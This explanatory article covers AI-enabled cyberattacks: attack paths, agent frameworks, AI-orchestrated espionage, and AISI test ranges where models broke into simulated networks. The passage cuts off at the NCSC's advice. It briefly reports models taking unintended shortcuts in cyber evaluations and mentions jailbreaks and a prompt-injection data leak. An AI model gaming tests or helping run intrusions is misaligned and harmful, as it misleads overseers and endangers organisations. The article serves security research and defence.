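# AI-enabled cyber threats: autonomous attack path discovery, long-running campaigns, and data leaks through prompts

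## How intrusions work and what it means for an AI to run one

AI-enabled cyber threats are attacks on computer systems in which an AI system does some or all of the work. The field also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, because companies now let these systems read confidential email, documents and code. Attackers have used software for as long as networks have existed, but for most of that time the software did the repetitive tasks and people made the decisions.

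That division of labour changed during 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks by an international group of experts, stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. Cases later that year made this statement out of date. In September, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In most of the cyber operations the report describes, AI executed or orchestrated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what is typical.

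### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer system. It usually has six stages, with each stage building on the one before.

The intruder first chooses a target, which may be a specific ministry or company, or anyone whose machines have a known weakness. The intruder then finds out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works there and in what role. Much of this information is public. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), mentions staff who describe their employer's network on technical support forums, and documents whose hidden properties include the author's name and the software version.

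To get into a system, an intruder needs either a vulnerability or a person they can trick into giving up a password. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know of it, or has not yet fixed it, when an intruder uses it. Zero-days are expensive, and the NCSC notes that attackers generally try freely available tools first.

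The first machine an intruder compromises is seldom the one they want. It might be a receptionist's laptop, with access to little beyond the receptionist's own files. So the intruder tries to gain more rights, ideally those of an administrator, who can install software and read other people's data. The next stage is lateral movement, in which the intruder goes from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network, often by logging in with passwords found along the way. These two stages tend to alternate, since each new machine may hold passwords for further ones. The last stage is data exfiltration, which means moving confidential data out to someone who is not entitled to it. Some intruders prefer to alter or destroy things, or to sell their access to someone else.

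Published lists of the stages of an intrusion vary in detail. The NCSC uses four stages and notes that a persistent attacker may repeat them. The best-known list, the "kill chain", has seven. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the US defence company Lockheed Martin, set it out around 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The most detailed is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise* listed 14 goals until April 2026, when MITRE split "defense evasion" into two, according to its *Updates* (2026). The October 2026 *Updates* added techniques that involve AI, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

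Hutchins and colleagues argue that an intruder has to get through every stage of their chain, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. The argument is stronger for a campaign, meaning a set of intrusions that someone pursues for one purpose over days, weeks or months, often against several targets. Intruders reuse tools because new ones cost money, and defenders learn from each failed attempt what to look for. In the paper's example, defenders block a delivery in December and discover a zero-day in the process. The same group returns in March with the same exploit in new packaging, which gets past the December measures but is stopped by another block. By June the defenders have detection and blocks in place at several successive stages.

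That reasoning assumed that people carry out the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues contrasted viruses and worms, which spread by themselves, with targeted intrusions, in which somebody had to have "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. An AI system can now do that work. It also makes new tools easier to build. Anthropic describes a group whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt and redeployed its toolkit when security products detected it. Blocking one stage still stops an attempt, but the next attempt can come much sooner.

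### Attack paths

An intruder inside a real network can take many routes, some of which lead nowhere, which a list of stages doesn't show. An attack path is a sequence of steps from an attacker's starting point to a target, each made possible by the one before. It can be drawn as a route through a graph whose points are machines and accounts. An arrow connects one point to another if an intruder who controls the first can reach the second.

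Suppose an intruder starts at an entry point E and wants the contents of a data store D. The chance of getting from E to machine A is 0.5. From A the intruder can try D directly, with a chance of 0.2, or can go to machine B (0.6) and from there to D (0.5). If the steps are independent, the chances along a route multiply:

- E → A → D: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- E → A → B → D: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

The longer route is more likely to succeed, which is easy to miss when looking only at how close a machine is to the data. An intruder who can try both routes from A has an overall chance of success of 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.22. Closing either link of the detour lowers this to 0.10, whereas closing the direct link from A to D, the more obvious defence, lowers it only to 0.15. Closing the link from E to A blocks both routes.

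Defenders have drawn attack graphs since at least the early 2000s. Red teams, the specialists who attack an organisation's systems to test them, drew them by hand. *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) mentions diagrams on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards and calls the method impractical beyond a hundred points. The same year, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues showed how a computer could draw the graphs (reprinted in Longstaff and Wing, 2004, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*).

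Their graphs are more detailed than the example above, because each point stands for a state of the whole network, including the intruder's rights on every machine. Formally, an attack graph is a tuple G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ the possible transitions between them, S₀ the states in which the intruder may start and Sₛ those in which the intruder has succeeded. An attack is any sequence of transitions from a state in S₀ to one in Sₛ. The user writes a rule, for instance that an outsider never gains administrator rights on the database machine. A model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, then finds every way to break the rule.

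For a toy network with two target machines and four kinds of attack, the search covered 101 reachable states and took about five seconds. Adding two machines, four kinds of attack and some further weaknesses produced a graph of 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows, which took two hours to build.

A defender can use the graph to look for the smallest set of attack types whose removal would leave the intruder no route. Sheyner and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every large graph. Jha and colleagues therefore offer an approximation. The graph also helps defenders decide where to place alarms. Using made-up detection rates, the researchers calculated that an intruder in the toy network had a 0.2 chance of reaching the database unnoticed. A sensor on the database machine lowered that chance to 0.16, and one on the previously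 unmonitored connection between the two target machines lowered it to 0.025.

Tracing an attack path in advance requires knowing which machines exist and what connects them. The defender knows this, or should, but an intruder starts with almost nothing and finds the connections by trying them, mapping the network while moving through it. For a long time this took a person, because a fixed script cannot adapt to a network its writer never saw.

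### Agents and agentic frameworks

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model chooses a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text before it chooses again. If a login fails, for example, the model reads the error message before choosing its next step. This feedback lets an agent explore an unfamiliar network.

An agentic framework is the software around the model. It runs one or more agents, gives them tools, stores what they find and hands out tasks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a 2026 engineering post by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, describes the parts of a commercial service for legitimate customers. A loop calls the model and passes its requests to the right tool. A workspace lets the model run code and edit files. A log, kept outside both, records everything that has happened.

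The log matters most for long jobs. Work that lasts for days produces far more text than a language model can take in at once, and programs sometimes crash. In Anthropic's design, a new copy of the loop reads the log and continues from the last recorded event, and a fresh workspace can replace a failed one. Frameworks can also divide work among agents. To build software over several hours, Anthropic used one agent to plan, another to write and a third to evaluate, with structured files carrying the state of the work between sessions.

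An intruder can use the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which Claude kept files on the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. These files let the operators resume after an interruption without reconstructing earlier work, and hand the operation to colleagues.

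An agent with memory can still be unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to long sequences, in which agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of their situation and failed to recover from simple errors. The Last Ones, a test attack on a simulated company, has 32 steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot repair a mistake would complete the whole sequence about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would complete the sequence about 72% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden jump in what it can attack.

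Retries also improve the intruder's chance of success. On the longer route in the example above, three independent tries at every step would raise it from 0.15 to about 0.72. Real tries are not independent, since the same wrong password will fail again, and each try gives the defender another chance to notice. But an agent that reads the error and tries something else gets part of the benefit, and it can keep trying with little effort.

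In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score, yet it used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. They think the group stood out because its software framework let the model chain the stages of an attack together and act on the results.

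Agents need data and passwords for legitimate work too, so an AI system that holds private data is itself a target. The attacker may not have to break in, because they can hide instructions in material that the system reads. This is called indirect prompt injection. In one case, EchoLeak, an email could make Microsoft's assistant leak data.

### Four degrees of human involvement

"The AI carried out the attack" can mean several things. A useful way to sort cases is by which decisions people kept for themselves.

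| Degree | What the AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Answers questions, writes code, suggests steps | Everything, and they carry out the steps themselves |
| The AI acts between approval gates | Carries out whole stretches of the intrusion, then waits | The target, and at each gate whether to go on |
| The AI runs unattended on a goal a human set | Carries out the intrusion without waiting for anyone | The goal, at the start |
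| The AI attacks something no human chose | Picks the target as well as the steps | Nothing about this target |

An approval gate is a point at which an operation waits for a human decision before continuing. The 2025 espionage campaign had several. According to Anthropic, people approved the move from surveying to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. Anthropic also estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That share would be much the same if nobody had approved anything, so the degrees of autonomy are based on decisions rather than on how much of the work the AI does.

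Some cases are borderline. If a person approves every request without reading it, the operation is close to unattended. If a person tells an agent to break into any machine with a certain flaw, the operation counts as unattended on a human goal, because the person chose the class of victims. The last degree is for attacks on targets outside anything people asked for. An operation can also change degree partway through, for instance if an agent surveys a network unattended and then waits for permission to enter.

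An older scale instead grades how much a system can do. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to security work, from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, at which AI handles all security tasks under all conditions without human intervention. In June 2025 the paper placed most real systems in the middle and called full autonomy an aspiration. A system that is good at one narrow kind of attack might rank low on this scale and still break into a target nobody had chosen.

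It is still hard to tell how common each degree is. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 69 percent used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement. This suggests that attackers used AI far more to prepare for intrusions than to control live ones. However, the figures record which tasks people brought to the model, not who made the decisions, and 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study period to 56 percent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

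Research prototypes are more autonomous, at least on the attacking side. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive agent systems with 35 defensive ones. The offensive systems largely ran without human approval, while most of the defensive ones kept a person in the loop and had limited authority to act. This is probably partly because a defensive agent that guesses wrong may shut down its own company's network, while an offensive one only loses an attempt.

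## The Last Ones: a 32-step test attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, has measured their cyber abilities since 2023. It began by questioning models in conversation. As the models improved, AISI gave them tasks that required breaking into something, and then simulated networks where they had to complete an entire intrusion. The Last Ones is one of these networks, and a model completed it for the first time in April 2026.

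### From single puzzles to whole networks

Most of AISI's cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the model finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. The easiest suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, and the hardest, the expert tasks, require at least ten years in the field. No model could solve the expert tasks before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

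A flag challenge tests one skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defences. Experts fill each range with machines, services and vulnerabilities that together form an attack path. AISI gives an agent access to the network and an objective, and the agent has to find and follow the path without help. Besides the technical skills that flag challenges test, the agent needs to plan, remember what it has found and recover when an approach fails.

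The Last Ones simulates a small company with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover choosing a target or breaking in.

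AISI counts how many steps an agent completes and whether it reaches the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study that reuses the range data, reports that the agent learns only whether it has finished and gets no signal of partial progress. The agent can still see whether its own commands worked, as a human intruder would.

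A second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. It also has sections of ordinary office IT, which affected the results.

### The spring 2026 results

In AISI's April test, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

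AISI then received a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), identifies the newer checkpoint as the version Anthropic had given to a restricted group of organisations in April. The first evaluation therefore understated the capabilities of the model these organisations were using.

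With only ten attempts, a result of 6 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, at the 95% confidence level. For 3 in 10, the interval is about 7% to 65%. These intervals overlap so much that The Last Ones alone cannot show that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5, but other evidence suggests it is. Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed Cooling Tower at the time. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. However, AISI's cyber ranges were among the tests that contributed most to the Mythos result, so the index is only partly independent of them.

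A model can also score well by taking a shortcut the testers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it checked sometimes tried this in cyber tests. However, AISI's staff read the records of its published evaluations and know of no case that inflated a result.

### What a larger token budget buys

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and is a rough measure of computing effort. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Because reading counts, an agent that rereads its earlier work before each step uses up its budget quickly.

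AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions, and the same models would have looked much less dangerous.

The puzzles show a similar effect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens, but doubling again from 50 million would take another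 50 million.

Even so, AISI calculates that a 100-million-token attempt on the range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, which is far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. A fairer measure is the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If an $85 attempt succeeds three times in ten, each success costs about $283. The cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for the task, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

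The effect of going beyond 100 million tokens is less clear. In May AISI expected further improvement, especially from recent models. McFadyen and colleagues looked at the slope of each model's curve at that limit and counted a model as levelling off if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. Three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early on. The newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off at a high average short of the full 32 steps, so its remaining failures probably had some cause other than a lack of tokens.

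### The arithmetic of long chains

The completion rates given earlier for a 32-step attack (19% at 95% reliability per step and 72% at 99%) assume that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing n steps is then pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step.

The formula also works backwards. A completion rate P implies a reliability per step of P^(1/32):

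- 3 completions in 10: 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963
- 6 completions in 10: 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

By this estimate, the completion rate doubled because the error rate per step fell from about 3.7% for the older Mythos checkpoint to about 1.6% for the newer one.

The calculation is only a guide, because real agents retry. Without retries, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish all 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. With up to three independent tries at each step, its reliability per step would rise to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and it would finish 77% of the time. Retries help less than this in practice, but the 98.4% figure is still closer to the chance that the agent eventually gets past a step than to the share of commands that work the first time.

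The steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds 99.5% of the time on each of 31 steps and 70% of the time on the remaining one, its completion rate is again 60% (0.995³¹ × 0.7 ≈ 0.60). Most of its failures would come at that one step. Perfecting that step would raise the completion rate to about 86%, while perfecting the other 31 would raise it only to 70%.

The published averages fit steps of unequal difficulty somewhat better than steps of equal difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If all steps were equally hard, that average would imply a reliability of about 95.3% per step and about two completions in ten attempts, but the model had none. The older Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those 220 steps, so the seven failed runs reached step 18 on average, whereas equal difficulty would have stopped them at around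 step 12. With so few attempts, either gap could be chance. But AISI also saw GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), keep pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stall there.

A model that stalls like this may lack the technical skill for the step, or it may have lost track of a long operation. We can't tell which from the number of steps completed. The difference matters for predicting how future models will perform, because better memory and planning could fix the second problem without the model learning anything new about security.

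### Time horizons

A range gives a single score for one long attack. To track progress over several years, AISI uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a chosen reliability. AISI measures length by how long the task takes a human expert, not the model.

AISI gives a model many of its flag challenges, which take a person anywhere from minutes to hours. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years are comparable. AISI then fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes, meaning the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's.

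AISI found that the horizons of the best models grew roughly exponentially over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. The revision raises the estimated growth in one year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

AISI reports that the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so the estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models. AISI derives a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the horizons that the evaluation group METR measured on software engineering tasks. The human times used for comparison are less reliable, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

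Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The method began to fail at this point because tasks that a model nearly always solves can show that its horizon is long but not how long. In May, AISI declined to say whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

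The token limit also affects the horizon. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because every task in the set is shorter than that.

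Progress also appears faster with the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. This shortens the doubling time by about three-eighths. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress under one particular token limit, which an attacker could exceed.

AISI does not use its ranges to calculate horizons, because it had only two ranges. The 20 hours that an expert would need for The Last Ones therefore isn't directly comparable to a 14-hour horizon. A 20-hour attack made up of 32 fairly short steps may be easier for an agent than a single problem that takes a person 20 hours to solve.

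### How far this carries over to a real company

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI limited its conclusion to these conditions because of how the range was designed.

The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and no software to detect and block them. An agent also loses nothing by setting off an alarm, so it can keep trying things until something works. In a monitored network, each attempt would risk detection, and that risk would add up over a long attack. If every step carried a 5% chance that someone noticed and threw the intruder out, only 19% of 32-step attacks would go undetected. An agent that otherwise finished 60% of the time would finish about 12% of the time, and retries would lower that further. An agent might behave more cautiously under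 those conditions, but this test cannot show whether it would, because it does not penalise setting off alarms.

How much this matters depends on the victim. The Last Ones is nothing like a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but many smaller organisations are much closer to it. An attacker who doesn't care which of them to rob can try a large number and accept a low success rate. AISI's simple agent software also limited the models, and a determined attacker could improve on it.

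The most serious limitation of The Last Ones is that its builders planted a route through the range, with a weakness at each step for the agent to find. A real network may have no such route. An intruder may spend days on a machine that leads nowhere, and part of the skill is recognising this and giving up. The spring 2026 results provide little evidence of whether agents can do that.

Later tests have overtaken those results. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose maker has since released its parameters, completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models completed a better-protected range with no planted attack route.

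## Zero Energy: a test network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every run that finished. The range has no planted route, so this is the clearest published evidence that AI models can discover attack paths as well as follow them.

The evidence supports some conclusions but not others, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

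### Following a route and finding one

On a range with a planted route, an agent can count on a way through because every step has a solution that someone already knew.

Zero Energy's designers tried to leave no way in. An agent attacking the network may be following leads that go nowhere. It cannot succeed by guessing what the designers had in mind, so if it gets in, it has found a weakness they missed.

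Programs that draw attack graphs search through combinations of attacks that a person has already listed. If an agent works out a new kind of attack, the defender's graph won't include it, and could show no route to the data when one exists.

Success on such a range is more informative, but the range is harder to score. Without a known route, evaluators can't count steps as they did in The Last Ones, and nobody can say beforehand how long the attack would take an expert. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much harder.

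A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may have been too weak or the network may have had no way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If AISI had tested only that model, it might have concluded that the network was secure.

The consultancy Booz Allen makes a similar distinction when it scores how well models find flaws in program code. Its easy test uses planted vulnerabilities, while its difficult one requires models to find new ones.

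### The network and its defences

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The work included threat modelling, or listing who might attack a system and how before settling its defences. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

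The network has three separate parts for ordinary company business, systems management and research. Administrators have a dedicated machine for sensitive work, and the network encrypts or signs its internal traffic. Unlike The Last Ones, this network has software on its machines that detects and blocks attacks automatically.

The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. AISI gave them only this objective, and nobody helped them afterwards. They had no internet access, so they could not look up techniques or download tools.

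SpecterOps (2026), one of the network's builders, announced in June that it was joining the cyber defence partner programme run by OpenAI, which developed the tested models. There is no sign that this commercial connection affected the test, but it is one more reason to want results for other companies' models, which AISI expects to test.

### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
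|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026) uses this time in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but it is the best of twelve runs, and the median run took almost three times as long. Some press coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, so the results don't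 show how much faster the models are than people.

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt on The Last Ones. Since no run failed, each success took roughly as many tokens as a single run. AISI tested this model from 10 to 13 November, and twelve runs of that length fit into four days only if several go on at once. An attacker with enough computing power could likewise attack several companies in parallel.

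At the 95% confidence level, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of 74% or more, and eleven in eleven with 72% or more. These estimates are much firmer than any from the spring tests. However, they describe repeated attacks on one network, and AISI has only that network from which to estimate how many well-defended networks a model could get through.

A reader also cannot tell from the number of successes how many routes the network had. Fixing one weakness might have stopped all 23 successful runs if they all depended on it, but a defender would have had much more to do if the runs took different routes.

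AISI has publicly described how the models succeeded only in general terms. The models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses about how the well-defended services behaved and designing experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. According to Zorz, this work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI calls it "original and experimental security research" and had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

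The gap between the models is wider on Zero Energy than on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, reported average success rates on simulated network attacks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. A test that both models nearly always pass cannot show how far apart they are, a problem AISI met earlier with its time horizons. Zero Energy may instead overstate the gap, because a model that fails one step from the goal gets the same result as one that never leaves its starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close to succeeding.

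AISI had expected the range to remain a useful test for longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests the first time AISI ran them, as Constantin reports. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026 and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. Two models now score at or near 100% on Zero Energy, so success rate no longer separates the strongest models, although time and cost still do.

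### Disabled safeguards

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the cyber safeguards OpenAI applies to the public version. Someone trying the same attack with the public version would have to get past refusals, monitoring and account checks. OpenAI reports that in a set of jailbreak tests, which use requests designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

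A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring for a single question than for a whole intrusion. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten such requests would get through about six times in ten (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). But an intrusion lasting hours requires the model to keep complying, and every refusal gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. Assuming independence may understate the chance of continued compliance, since a disguise that works once may keep working.

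The test therefore provides no evidence that a member of the public can use the model to break into a company. It still supports the conclusion about the model's own ability, which matters for anyone the safeguards do not stop. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers approved security users a version with fewer refusals but still monitors them. Someone who stole the model's parameters or ran an open-weight model of similar ability would not be monitored.

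### No security team

Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to alarms. AISI accepts that the results therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage in a live network.

Some evidence suggests that detection would be a real obstacle. Irregular also scored how well models evade defences, and GPT-6 Astra got 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though the newer model was much better at breaking into systems.

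The result applies almost unchanged to a company with no security team. A company with one would still need to act quickly, since the fastest run could finish in a single night.

### The unintended foothold

AISI intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, then reach the internal systems from there. A configuration error let them skip that first stage. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively started from what security testers call assumed compromise, where the test begins as if an intruder already had a foothold.

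The test showed that the models could go from a foothold without credentials to administrator control of the research systems. This covers the later stages of an intrusion, in which an attacker gains rights and moves through the network. News reports that the models "broke into" a hardened network overstate the result, because the test did not show that they could get in from outside. Intruders can get a first foothold by other means, such as tricking an employee.

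The error also complicates the claim about discovery, because the models did not face the network its designers had intended. A route that depends on a builder's mistake is weaker evidence than one through defences that worked as planned. The error is still a fairly realistic weakness, since nobody planted it and real networks are full of mistakes that their owners don't know about. The claim also does not rest on the error alone, because the original research that AISI describes targeted the hardened services themselves. AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

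### How hardened the network was

Zorz lists further ways Zero Energy fell short of a fully protected network. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Many real companies are further behind, which if anything makes the result more relevant to them, but the delay matters more for claims about the best-defended targets.

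OpenAI makes such a claim by rating both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as "Critical" for cyber capability, one level above its "High" rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

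AISI says its results support the Critical rating for the two Astra models, and the difference between their results and GPT-5.6 Sol's fits OpenAI's ratings. But the results support only the second criterion, because one simulated network cannot test the first, and even that support depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if Zero Energy, with some protections off and an opening in its outer defences, was well defended but not fully hardened. In that case, AISI's results are strong evidence that models can find their own attack paths, but weaker evidence that they have crossed OpenAI's threshold.

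The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. AISI calls such a setup unusual today. This could bias the result either way. SpecterOps estimates that a large organisation may have billions of attack paths, which gives an intruder far more to find but also gives an agent far more places to get lost. Zero Energy did not test how well the models cope with a network of that size.

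AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better agent software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve on them. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, but not of their odds against a real company with similar defences. The models had a head start and no opponents, so twelve out of twelve probably overstates how often they would succeed from outside against active defenders.

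### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes at length. The agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, but it warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The companies most at risk are those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC wrote for organisations that run important services. The agency expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

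Any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, according to the NCSC, so an organisation should look again at risks it once decided to accept. Its advice to technical teams has three parts:

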